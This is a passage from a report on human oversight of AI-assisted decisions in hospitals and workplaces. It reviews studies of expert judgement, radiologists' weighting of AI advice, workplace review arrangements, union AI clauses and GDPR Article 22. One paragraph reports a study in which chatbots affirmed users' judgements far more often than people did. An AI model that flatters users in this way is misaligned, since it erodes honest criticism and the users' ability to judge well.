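5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and work out how often the shuffled judgements beat the real ones. (Ties go either way at random.)

An expert who relies only on the recorded facts has no basis for treating twins differently, so swapping her judgements between them makes no difference to her results on average. If swapping nearly always makes her results worse, she must have used information that wasn't recorded. The share from the last step is a p-value, roughly the probability of doing this well by luck.

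Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The physicians had to decide whom to admit and could consult the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a points system from 2000 that combines nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin.

The physicians admitted 86% of the patients, though only about 42% of all the patients turned out to need it. They were right in 55% of cases. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right in 60%. It would have admitted 98% of the patients who needed it, compared with the physicians' 99%. Judging by accuracy alone, a hospital might conclude that it could leave the decision to the score.

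The test suggests, however, that the physicians used relevant information beyond the nine facts. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine, swapping the physicians' decisions within a pair would have changed the number of errors in only 44. In 42 of those, the physicians had admitted the patient who needed it and sent the other home. In the remaining 2, they had done the opposite. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

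So the physicians knew something that the score left out, possibly whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not among the nine facts. But this knowledge seldom showed in their decisions, partly because they admitted nearly everybody. The result also applies only to algorithms that use those nine facts. Adding blood thinner use to the score might reduce the physicians' advantage.

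The test assumes that the expert's decision does not change the outcome. Admitting a patient could change it, since a patient has to be in hospital to receive urgent treatment there. In these hospitals a different specialist usually decided on the treatment, and the researchers counted readmissions of patients whom the physicians had sent home. Both facts reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

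ExpertTest shows only that complementarity is possible. To find out whether people achieve it, researchers need the person's unaided answer, the AI's answer and the final decision for each case. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) uses such data from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision.

### Finding the cases where judgement helps

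A hospital may know that physicians add information on average but not which patients they should see. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) presents a method for deciding this. It starts with the algorithms an organisation could realistically use and groups together cases whose outcomes none of those algorithms can usefully distinguish. Within each group, it checks whether the expert's judgements still follow the outcomes. If they do, the method uses them to adjust the prediction, and otherwise it ignores them.

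*Y* is the outcome and *Ŷ* is the expert's judgement, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Their covariance, Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*), measures how much they move together. The researchers prove that within a group, the adjusted prediction's mean squared error is lower than that of any of the algorithms by at least 4 × Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)², less a small allowance for imperfect grouping.

Suppose half the patients in a group are ill and no algorithm can tell which half. The best algorithm can only predict a 50% chance of illness for everyone, with a mean squared error of 0.25. If a physician correctly identifies 70% of the ill patients and 70% of the healthy ones, the covariance between her judgement and the patients' actual condition is 0.1, and using her judgement lowers the error by 0.04, to 0.21.

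The researchers tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to recognise a partly or fully collapsed lung, and the majority view of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But all eight algorithms gave the same positive answer for 148 of the X-rays, nearly 30%, and here the radiologists could still tell some patients apart. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not:

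| Who decides | Healthy patients cleared (of 42) | Ill patients wrongly cleared (of 106) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight algorithms | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 41 |

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on these X-rays. That is true on the measure they used, a correlation on which a constant answer scores zero. However, giving the radiologists the final say would barely have reduced the number of errors, and it would have sent some ill patients home. Like the HR manager's judgements, theirs are valuable as evidence but much less valuable as a replacement for the algorithm's.

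These radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no information the algorithms lacked. But they read the same images differently, so complementarity can come from skill as well as context. Radiologists who also knew the patient's history might have added more.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, returned to the patients with gastrointestinal bleeding and used the method to sort them into seven groups. Using the physicians' decisions in every group lowered the mean squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They then examined policies that, for each group, admit everyone, discharge everyone, or leave the decisions to the physicians.

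One of these policies left a single group to the physicians and automated 86% of decisions. It would have admitted only 53.6% of the patients who didn't need it, compared with the physicians' 77.0%. But it would have admitted 97.4% of those who did need it, below the 99% that clinical guidelines expect. A policy that matched the physicians on both measures automated just 7.6% of decisions, all for the patients at highest risk, whom the physicians had admitted anyway. The method can show a hospital where judgement matters most, but in this case it could automate few decisions without some loss of safety.

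Letting people override an algorithm freely also makes it harder to build a good one. Suppose one physician ignores a risk score for patients with high blood pressure and another ignores it for patients aged 65 or over. The score matters only for the patients on whom a physician follows it, so the best score for one physician may not be the best for the other. According to *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, a developer can build a score that works nearly as well as possible for both if the physicians' reasons for ignoring it follow fairly simple patterns. To do this, the developer has to find out when the physicians override the score.

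### How much is context worth on average?

People who ask for a human decision often hope to explain unusual circumstances. The surgeon Atul Gawande gives the example of a formula that predicts well who will go to the cinema next week. Anyone who knows that a person is in bed with a broken leg will make a better prediction for that person than the formula does. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) studied how much such explanations are worth across all the cases in which a person might offer one.

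In this model, *n* yes-or-no facts describe a person, and a rule turns them into the true answer, such as how severe an illness is. Doctors and algorithms both have a few standard facts, such as test results. An algorithm also receives many of the other facts, but the selection is the same for every patient. A doctor can take in fewer of them, but can learn the ones that matter for a particular patient through conversation.

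Iakovlev and Liang define the value of context as

*v* = max *u*(*H*) − *u*(∅)

*H* is any set of extra facts small enough for the human to take in, *u*(*H*) is the person's payoff when the human knows those facts, and *u*(∅) is the payoff when the human knows only the standard ones. The definition favors the human because it assumes the conversation brings out the best possible set.

For some rules, a conversation is very valuable. Suppose the answer is +10 if the first two facts match and −10 if they don't. A doctor who knows only the first fact has to guess 0, but hearing the second gives her the right answer. If the answer depends only on the first fact and she already knows it, the conversation adds nothing.

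Iakovlev and Liang then assume that the person does not know in advance which of the extra facts matter, or in which direction. They also assume that having more facts allows for more complicated rules but doesn't make the answer more predictable overall. Under these assumptions, the expected value of context shrinks to zero as the number of facts, *n*, grows.

In the proof, adding more facts has two opposing effects on how far a doctor's estimate can move. Suppose there are 10 extra facts and she can learn up to 5. She could learn any of 638 sets, and each leaves at least 32 combinations of unknown facts to average over. With 20 facts, of which she can learn up to 10, there are more than 600,000 sets, but each leaves at least 1,024 combinations. Having more sets makes it likelier that one of them will move her estimate a long way. But if the sets behaved like independent draws, the thousandfold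 increase in sets would make the expected largest movement only about one and a half times as large, while the extra averaging would make each movement between five and six times smaller.

A person who wants an accurate answer should therefore prefer the algorithm once there are enough facts. If the doctor sees 10% of the facts and the algorithm sees 90%, 14 facts are enough under fairly mild conditions. Someone who dislikes risk and whose wage depends directly on the evaluation should instead prefer the human evaluator, because a less informed evaluator gives estimates closer to the average.

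The result has important exceptions. Context can still be valuable if only a few facts matter and a conversation can cover them all. It can also be valuable if people know in advance which facts matter, as in Iakovlev and Liang's example of a patient who lived near Chernobyl in 1986 and is now seeing a doctor about a possible thyroid condition.

The theorem's model also leaves out several things a person may offer, including empathy and information unavailable to the algorithm. The doctor in the model sees only some of the facts the algorithm sees. The HR manager who phones a supervisor and learns of an unrecorded transfer has information the model excludes, so the theorem does not imply that her call is worthless.

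Iakovlev and Liang do not model expertise, so what follows is an inference. Their exceptions describe much of what this report calls domain context and workforce context. An experienced HR manager knows that a recent transfer, a faulty headset or an illness can distort a score, and that most other things an employee might mention cannot. A short conversation can be useful in a field with such knowledge, but in a field without it, a sympathetic listener who collects a few facts about each person will add very little on average.

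The model may even overestimate inexperienced reviewers, because it assumes that the human interprets every fact correctly. A fact can mislead a real reviewer who doesn't know what it means. On the other hand, if an expert can list the facts that matter, her employer can use that list to collect the data. Once the software has those data, her advantage is limited to facts that only a person can obtain or interpret.

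### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of what people do with extra information. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history added, with an AI's predictions added, and with both added. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was a 2019 image model that used only the X-ray.

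The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the participants' own would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so the participants' predictions could have improved on the AI's alone.

The clinical history brought the participants' assessments 4% closer to the experts' on average. The AI's predictions produced no significant improvement, although the participants moved 18% closer to the AI. Their assessments improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when it was uncertain. They also took about 4% longer with the AI.

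Agarwal and colleagues describe what went wrong with a formula for how a person updates a belief:

final log-odds = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (own log-odds)

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, with 0 meaning 50%. An ideal reasoner would have *b* = *d* = 1 and count only the evidence that the AI adds to what she already knows. The radiologists had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own opinion. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

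The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates the probability at 50%, while the AI's estimate is 30%. Since 30% is well above the 10% average, she takes it as further evidence of disease, and with the weights above she would raise her estimate to about 59%. But the AI's estimate probably reflects the same shadow and is lower than hers, so she may well have reason to lower her own.

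This second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, does more damage because it can move a person's judgment in the wrong direction. Someone who only gives the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction, so its advice can't make her decisions worse.

Given this behaviour, Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide which cases. If missing a disease is harmful enough, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should decide without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI should decide the other half alone. An ideal reasoner would use the AI's advice much more often, so better training could change how the cases should be divided.

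The history may help less than it appears to. The five experts had read it too, so participants who received it may have agreed with them more partly because they shared the same information. The experts' view is also only a substitute for the truth, since most of these conditions have no definitive test. But the history probably does help. For example, a persistent cough makes a shadow more likely to be pneumonia and less likely to be cancer.

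Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists gained from the AI. Agarwal and colleagues report that a better predictor was how well radiologists could judge their own accuracy, and *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found the same. This makes sense in terms of *X* and *U*, because the manager who knows how noisy her judgements are can decide for herself to move only a third of the way. An employer could help by regularly telling reviewers which of their overrides were right.

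Outside experiments, reviewers differ widely in how often they accept an AI's findings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted almost all of them. Overall, they rejected 30% at first and 12% by the second year.

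The radiologists may have learned when to trust the tool, or they may have stopped looking so carefully. The number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled over the period. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of whether radiologists read scans correctly. Whatever the explanation, if one reviewer at a hospital rejects half of the AI's findings and another rejects almost none, they are very unlikely to both be giving those findings the right weight.

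Similar problems occur outside medicine. Iakovlev and Liang cite a study of hiring tests by Hoffman and colleagues and a study of judges by Angelova and colleagues as evidence that algorithmic recommendations sometimes lead people to make less accurate predictions. Angelova and colleagues also found signs that some judges paid attention to irrelevant facts about defendants. Those judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but it added noise to their decisions.

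### Reminding people what the AI cannot see

If reviewers count the same evidence twice, it seems sensible to tell them what information the AI has and lacks. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 664 people recruited online to predict house prices. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a price estimate from a simple statistical model. The model used five of those facts, but not the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating or a rating of the materials and finish.

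One group received no information about this gap. Another learned about it once, at the start, and a third also saw a reminder next to every house. All of them practised on 12 houses, learning the real price after each guess, and then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback.

| Group | How much closer than the model to the real price |
|---|---|
| No prompt | $17,466 |
| One prompt at the start | $15,560 |
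| Prompt at the start and reminders | $20,226 |

All three groups beat the model, so people can make good use of facts that an algorithm lacks. But neither kind of prompt significantly changed overall accuracy. The reminders did change how participants with a lot of experience browsing homes used the model. They had tended to disregard it, but with reminders they relied more on a combination of its estimate and the missing facts.

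A single prompt at the start increased the errors of less experienced participants. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the prompt made them aware of a gap without helping them fill it, so they adjusted their predictions in the wrong way. During practice, for example, inexperienced participants who had received a prompt tried to use the type of heating, which added almost nothing to the information the model already had. They stopped once they had seen enough real prices.

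The feedback probably explains why the prompts had so little effect. Even without a prompt, participants learned from the 12 practice houses that bathrooms and finish mattered. Finding the missing facts was also unusually easy, because they were among only eight on the screen. The task resembles Iakovlev and Liang's exception, in which a few facts matter and a person can consider all of them. An HR manager has to discover the missing facts herself and may never learn whether an employee she dismissed would have done well.

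So a label that reads "this score does not include transfers" mainly helps a manager who already knows how a transfer affects a score. For anyone else, the employer would have to add guidance on how far to adjust the score, or feedback on past cases.

### When the AI sees more

These experiments used old or very simple systems: a points score from 2000, image models from around 2019 and a statistical model with five inputs. The trials in Pakistan tested newer chatbots, but the physicians there diagnosed written cases and had no patient to question, so those trials provide little evidence about the value of private information. Current AI models can read clinical notes alongside an X-ray, so a hospital could now give the AI much of the history that only the radiologists had in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, if privacy rules allow it.

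Suppose the call centre connects its software to the staff rota and the HR files, and the variance of what the software misses falls from 1 to 1/4. The manager's estimate is as noisy as before. The best weight to give it drops from one third to one ninth, and using it at that weight reduces the software's error by 11% instead of 33%. If she replaces the software's estimate with her own, the error becomes eight times as large instead of twice as large.

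As software becomes better informed, letting a reviewer override it without restriction does more harm, even if she is as good as ever. Her knowledge keeps its value only if her judgments become more consistent or she concentrates on information the software still lacks.

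## Whose knowledge oversight should draw on

An employer who wants informed reviewers has to decide whose information to use. The people who know why a score is wrong often have no power to change it, and some of them would benefit if it changed.

### The case for context

The argument for involving people who know the work has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Many AI errors are invisible in the output alone.
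2. Some of the facts that would reveal them are missing from the system.
3. People who do or manage the work know those facts.
4. A reviewer who knows them will catch more errors.
5. Employers can give such people enough time and authority to act.
6. So employers should assign oversight to these people, or at least base it on what they know.

The two halves of the conclusion lead to very different arrangements. A warehouse could have its shift leaders review every productivity flag, or it could leave the reviewing to HR and ask shift leaders to tell HR each Friday who had spent time training new colleagues. Most of the objections are stronger against the first arrangement than the second.

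A score of 31 looks the same whether an employee is slow or the software has compared him with the wrong colleagues. An analyst with a thousand results can spot a sudden breakdown without knowing anything about the work, but most patterns need interpretation. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes a pump manufacturer whose software picks out unusual sensor readings from customers' pumps. Data analysts can work out which data triggered an alert, but they need service technicians, and sometimes the engineers who develop the pumps, to judge whether the reading means trouble or is merely rare. Similarly, an analyst at the call centre would see that everyone on the complaints line scores badly, and might wrongly conclude that the company puts its worst staff there.

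Employers should often give the AI the facts it is missing, but somebody first has to notice that a fact is missing, and that is usually a person who does the work. At the pump manufacturer, once technicians and analysts understand why the AI flagged a reading, they write a new rule into a second, simpler program, where staff can look up the reason for any alarm. If employers can supply the missing facts this way, people with context will spend less time correcting outputs and more time telling developers what to record. They will still be needed for facts that nobody should record. For example, a packer may be happy for her supervisor to know about her shoulder injury but not want it in a productivity database.

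**What if no single person knows enough?** In the warehouse example, any two of the three missing facts would have cleared the packer, but a different person probably knew each one. Asking three people one question each is easier than finding one person who knows everything, but the employer needs to know whom to ask, and someone has to ask them. Christina Colclough, a labour consultant interviewed in Pondering AI's *Keeping Work Human with Dr. Christina Colclough* while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, describes companies where top management tells the IT department to buy a system that HR then uses. Nobody is clearly responsible for checking whether the system suits the workplace, which she calls "managerial fuzz". One chief executive told her that his managers had no time to learn how to govern such tools because the company introduced a new one every four months on average.

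The weakest premise is that better-informed people will catch more errors. Experiments have shown that people with extra information can still make decisions worse by overriding the AI. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2026) explains this by arguing that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore an AI's advice when they would benefit most from it. He thinks decision makers who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to defer to the AI.

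That is good advice when the person and the AI have the same facts. It is less convincing when the AI lacks a decisive fact, because the case may then be difficult only for the AI. The complaints-line employee's file is easy for anyone who knows about his transfer. Still, the HR manager could adopt a version of Himmelreich's rule by writing down a few facts before she opens any files and deferring to the score unless one of them applies.

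Local knowledge also comes mixed with prejudice and self-interest. A supervisor may assume that an employee is lazy, and an employee may remember only the facts that excuse him. Courts hear witnesses who have a stake in the outcome, but they test what those witnesses say and don't let them decide the case. An employer can likewise take a shift leader's statement that a packer spent ten hours training colleagues, check it against the rota, and have someone else make the decision about the packer.

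Experts in the work may also misunderstand how the AI fails, as the Allegheny County screeners did when they guessed wrong about what raised a score. Training can help, and so can having these experts work with data analysts. At the pump manufacturer, according to Herrmann, technicians gradually learned how to approach data analysis, and analysts learned more about pumps.

**How much staff time would the checks take?** If the call centre's software produced 500 cases a day, checking each for nine minutes would take 75 hours a day, or 375 hours in a five-day week. If 20 supervisors instead spent 15 minutes a week listing transfers, training duties and faulty equipment, and these lists affected 5% of the cases, HR could give only those 25 cases a day the nine-minute check. This would take about 24 hours a week, including the supervisors' time, and bring a good part of the benefit in a small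 fraction of the time. It would miss whatever the supervisors didn't think to list, so HR would also need to check a random sample of the other cases.

The argument therefore strongly supports oversight that draws on the knowledge of people close to the work. Its support for making them the reviewers is weaker, because their suitability depends on how well they judge and what they stand to gain.

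### Six candidates

| Candidate | What they know best | Power they usually have | What could bias them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain specialists | The field's standards and what a plausible error looks like | Considerable in medicine, much less in care work | Professional status |
| Frontline workers | How the work is really done | Little, unless a manager or a contract grants it | Workload, job security, fear of contradicting a manager |
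| Line managers and HR | Staffing, agreements, some personal circumstances | They confirm or cancel decisions | Cost targets, loyalty to a tool the employer bought |
| AI and compliance specialists | Known faults, patterns across many cases, legal duties | They can change or stop the system, or press for it | Reluctance to find fault with their own work |
| Worker representatives | Problems that recur across many workers | Whatever the law or a contract gives them | Members' interests over those of customers or other workers |
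| People decided about | Their own case | They can contest a decision if they know about it | They want a favourable result |

The person a decision is about often knows the case best but has the least say in it. Her interest in the outcome is the most obvious one in the table, so a reviewer can easily take it into account. A manager's interest in meeting a cost target is harder to see because it looks like ordinary good management.

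The AI specialists may not work for the employer. Colclough told Pondering AI that, according to people she considers well informed, outside suppliers provide 90% or more of companies' AI systems. If this rough estimate is anywhere near right, most employers depend on a supplier for knowledge of how their tools fail, and that supplier wants to sell them the next version.

Colclough wants representatives of the people affected by a system to help govern it, before and after it is introduced. She cites the Dutch government, which resigned over a discriminatory system for social benefits, and believes that representatives of the affected groups would have spotted the discrimination much earlier. They might well have, but their participation would have helped only if officials had been obliged to act on the warning, so they would have needed power as well as knowledge.

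### When managers and workers disagree

Herrmann also studied a German car manufacturer's chassis division, which had about 1,500 employees and was introducing software to predict machine failures. The software warned plant operators when sensor readings crossed certain thresholds. Early tests produced many false alarms, and an operator had to inspect the machine each time.

An operator might dismiss a warning late on a Friday because he knows that the machine always runs hot after a tool change. His manager might think he did it to avoid an inspection.

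Middle managers at the plant worried that operators might change the system's settings to give themselves less work. They considered letting only a few "key users" adjust the system and decide who would do which maintenance and when. Operators objected that key users would be too far from the machines to understand them. Both sides could easily be right, but the research at this plant included interviews with only four people, so it can't show how common either problem is.

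This disagreement is at least partly about facts, and the company could investigate it without taking the decision away from the operators. Suppose the operators dismiss 200 warnings a month, and a technician from another team picks 20 of these at random and inspects the machines that triggered them. If a fifth of the dismissals were wrong, the technician should find about four real faults, and the chance of finding none would be about 1%. After a month or two of inspections, managers would know whether their suspicion was justified.

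Other disagreements would survive any number of inspections. Return to the packer in the warehouse, whose agreed target is 50 items an hour and whom the software flags if she stays below 85% of it. She and her manager both know that she spent 10 of her 40 hours training new colleagues. She thinks training is work and should not count against her. On that view she packed 48 items an hour, or 96% of her target. Her manager thinks she should have trained them in a quieter week, and that the company needed those boxes packed. On that view she managed 36 an hour, or 72%. (Both leave aside the glassware.)

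The manager and the packer both know the relevant facts, but they disagree about whether the training should count, and someone with authority has to decide. A promise that reviewers will "take context into account" obscures this because it leaves open who decides which facts are context and which are excuses. If the manager always decides, the packer's knowledge influences the company only as far as the manager finds it persuasive.

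Managers and workers don't always disagree. When Colclough's aunt ran a conference centre in financial difficulty, consultants advised her to dismiss an older woman in the accounting department. The aunt objected strongly because the woman held the whole department together, even if her productivity scores might have been lower. This is only a family anecdote, but it shows a manager who knew her staff and had the authority to act on that knowledge, whereas a manager at head office with the same authority would have seen only the scores.

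### Keeping the organisation in the loop

Herrmann and the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer developed the idea of "keeping the organization in the loop" from the car plant. They believe that a person can oversee an AI system only if the organisation around them makes this possible. An operator may be technically able to reject a warning but still not do it, because nobody has given him time to investigate or he expects trouble if he is wrong.

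Herrmann lists eight practices that the organisation needs:

1. Managers set rules for who may change which outputs, and allow time for checking.
2. HR and team leaders train staff to reject or adjust outputs and encourage them to do it.
3. Staff record and discuss what they changed, and colleagues and supervisors support those who challenge the AI.
4. Anyone else whom a change affects learns about it.
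5. Managers watch for new laws, contracts, technologies and market conditions that call for different rules.
6. Someone tests the AI and also checks whether people's changes were reasonable.
7. Changes to single outputs inform changes to the system, with trials before anything becomes permanent.
8. The organisation adapts the underlying task, for instance by having staff form their own view before they see the AI's.

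Under these practices, a call centre HR manager who cancelled a dismissal because of a transfer would also record the reason. A colleague who noticed the same reason for the fifth time would have the software corrected. The supervisor on the complaints line would hear about the change, so he would know why his staff's scores had suddenly risen.

Herrmann (2025), in *Keeping the organization in the loop*, applies the idea specifically to oversight and acknowledges its difficulties. Managers must check that people with a veto are skilled enough to use it. They also can't assume that employees want to oversee an AI on top of their normal work. He says how to motivate them is an open research question. He also accepts that human involvement sometimes gives worse results than letting the AI lead.

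The evidence for the eight practices is rather thin. It comes mainly from interviews and group discussions in industrial maintenance, although Herrmann and Pfeiffer found support for similar practices in the literature on medical imaging. Several of the arrangements Herrmann compares were only options that people at the two companies had discussed. He also judges them by how much autonomy and learning they offer employees, and doesn't measure how many errors they prevent. The list of practices is most useful for finding out why a check that seems sound in theory has stopped working. Following it would take a lot of extra work, which Herrmann thinks is worthwhile mainly for companies that want to keep improving their processes.

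### Second opinions and conversations

Herrmann describes a layered review process. Operators may change the warning system themselves, but only as an experiment. A team of experienced operators, foremen and specialised workshops then tests the change against past cases and decides whether to keep it. This lets the people closest to the machines act quickly while preventing anyone from quietly changing the rules in their own favour.

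A second layer can also fix a review that does more harm than good. The earlier reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of correct answers, so if 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, she raises the number of errors to 57. If her changes take effect only when an equally good colleague agrees, he reviews just the 61 answers she wanted to change. If his judgements are independent of hers, he will confirm about 7 of her 12 good changes but only 2 or 3 of her 49 bad ones.

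| Arrangement | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| One reviewer | 8 | 49 | 57 |
| Two reviewers who must agree | about 13 | about 2 | about 15 |

The second opinion turns a harmful check into a useful one and requires only 61 extra reviews, but it lets about 13 errors through instead of 8. If a missed error does more than about ten times as much harm as a needless change, the company should let the first reviewer decide alone.

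All this depends on the colleague judging independently. If the colleague trusts her and confirms everything, the total goes back to 57. Two HR managers with the same training who look at the same file will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second reviewer should come from a different row of the table of candidates. A shift leader and a data analyst would be a better pair.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Isabella Banks (2026), a researcher in the Dutch AlgoSoc programme, draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through interaction with other people. She rejects the view that expertise is something a professional carries around and applies to an AI's output. If expertise does develop through interaction, oversight depends on the relationships that professionals who use a system have with each other,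 with its developers and with the people it affects. For example, professionals can help developers correct datasets and monitor models.

Banks worries that AI will weaken these relationships. A risk score or a fluent answer seems certain, so a professional may feel less need to ask a colleague. She also cites a study in which leading chatbots affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and suspects that users will tolerate less criticism once they are accustomed to this. These are predictions in an opinion piece, and the study doesn't show that professionals have stopped consulting one another. But the predictions fit the account of the restaurant crew member who hardly talked to his managers after software took over the assignments.

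Her advice seems to conflict with the calculation about second opinions, because people who discuss a case beforehand no longer judge it independently. An employer can get most of both benefits by having the two reviewers write down their verdicts separately, then discuss the cases on which they differ. In that discussion, the shift leader may learn why the software treats a wine glass and a towel alike, and the analyst may learn that this matters.

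### What US union contracts have secured

Workers can bargain for a say in such arrangements. In the United States, Lisa Kresge of the UC Berkeley Labor Center has compiled technology clauses from more than 500 union contracts. Katie Malone, who interviewed her for the news site Technical.ly, reports that the clauses often require notice of a new system, information about how it works and a formal role for workers in discussions about its use. Some require human oversight of decisions on safety or discipline. Others protect employees from blame for an automated system's errors (the "moral crumple zone" problem) or forbid employers to turn productivity gains into heavier workloads.

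The clauses differ greatly in how much power they give workers. A memorandum on AI from Harvard (2026) gives them very little. The university may use AI "in its sole discretion", while the union may raise concerns in a joint committee. The university would also bargain over AI's effects on working conditions, as far as federal labour law requires. *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding* (2026), a collection by the American Association of University Professors, includes a letter of agreement at Oregon State University that creates a joint committee to discuss generative AI and faculty working conditions. Another memorandum in the collection provides for discussions when a university uses AI to replace its staff's professional judgement.

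Hospital unions have gone further. Nurses at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital won the right to review AI technology before the hospital introduces it. Pat Kane, executive director of the New York State Nurses Association, calls this a first for nurses' contracts in the state. At Mission Hospital in North Carolina, the nurses' 2024 contract bars the hospital from using AI without the union's approval, according to the union's account in Healthcare Brew.

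The most ambitious agreement, which Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions (2025) reached in August 2025, requires AI to "harness the expertise of frontline workers" and complement clinical judgement. MIT Sloan (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive effort by a major healthcare employer and its unions to give workers a voice in every phase, from identifying the problem to training and help with job transitions. This is close to what the case for context supports, because workers can point out a missing fact before the system makes any decisions. Whether the agreement reduces errors will depend on how Kaiser carries it out.

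Nurses have some reason to want such clauses. In a survey reported by Healthcare Brew, 48% of respondents said automated reports often didn't match their own assessments, and 29% said they couldn't override the AI with their clinical judgement. The mismatches don't show whether the nurses or the reports were right. The lack of an override is more worrying, because it stops nurses from using what they know even when they are right.

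Unions can enforce these promises. The Washington-Baltimore News Guild challenged AI products that had produced inaccurate material at the news company Politico. According to Allwork.Space, the union complained that Politico had not provided negotiated safeguards or adequate editorial review, and an arbitrator found that management had violated the contract.

Few American workers have such protection, however. Unions represented 11.2% of wage and salary workers in 2025, according to federal figures cited by HR Leader. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,634 union members in early 2025. Only 38% said their contract had at least one clause on automated management or monitoring, and another 42% didn't know. The survey had no question about human review. Its closest question was about the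 right to dispute decisions based on data an employer collects, which at most 18% reported having. Only 12% reported a right to correct the data, a right that would help a worker whose score left out a transfer.

The same survey found that about a quarter of members understood how tracking tools affected their jobs but felt they had no meaningful input into how technology was used at work. Members covered by relevant clauses reported more understanding and more input. This may be because the clauses work, or because better-organised unions win clauses and also keep their members informed.

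### Why employers limit vetoes

Employers have reasons to resist strong worker vetoes, some of them good, but these reasons do not all apply to the same kind of veto. A worker might have the power to reject a single output, change the system's settings, or stop the employer from introducing a system at all.

For single outputs, the main concern is coordination. A packer who rejects her assignment may leave a lorry waiting elsewhere, and Herrmann warns of risks when other staff don't know whether someone's intervention is still in force. Employers also have to treat people consistently, which is difficult if every supervisor makes different exceptions, and they pay for mistakes. A clause that protects workers from blame for the system's errors is fair if they had no real chance to catch those errors, but it is much harder to defend if it also covers errors that workers introduce by overriding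 the system.

Changes to the settings raise the same suspicion that the car plant's managers expressed. Random inspections and a second layer of approval can address most of that suspicion without excluding the people who know the machines.

A veto over adoption is the most controversial kind, because a union could use it to block a tool that would help patients or customers but eliminate its members' jobs. LRI Online's *The AI Bargaining Wave Is Hitting Healthcare. Are You Ready?* (2026), written for employers, claims that unions make a popular issue a standard demand to get easy wins, then use it to recruit members. Rob Atkinson, head of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that union efforts to limit AI-driven productivity will slow wage and economic growth. He would rather improve programmes for workers who lose their jobs.

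These critics have interests of their own, and a demand that gains a union members can also be justified. But the objection about customers is serious. Nurses know a great deal about whether a monitoring tool works on their ward, which is a strong reason to let them test it and publish their objections. It is a weaker reason to give them the final decision, because the tool mainly benefits patients, who take no part in the negotiations.

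An employer could let workers suspend a single output without letting them make the final decision. A shift leader who knew of a missing fact would state it and stop the output for a day, and someone from another department would then decide. Delaying a dismissal by a day does almost no harm. In an emergency department, the same delay could kill a patient, so the person at the bedside needs the authority to act at once, with the review afterwards.

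## What the law requires of the person who oversees

An employer who lets a shift leader stop an AI system's output can later withdraw that permission unless a law or contract prevents it. Few laws on automated decisions do. Most establish when a person must take part, but fewer specify what she must know or may change, and hardly any protect her if she disagrees with the system.

### The "solely automated" loophole

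The European Union's general rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal effects or affect them about as seriously, as a dismissal does. The rule has exceptions, such as when a person gives explicit consent, but that person can still ask for a human to intervene, put their own case and contest the decision.

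If the call centre lets its software dismiss employees by itself, Article 22 applies and the company probably breaks it. Suppose the company then gives an HR manager 58 seconds to confirm each dismissal. It can now argue that a person makes the decision, so Article 22 no longer applies and the employee can't use it to demand a better review. A token check could therefore leave the employee with fewer rights than no check, which is why Green objected to so many policies with this wording.

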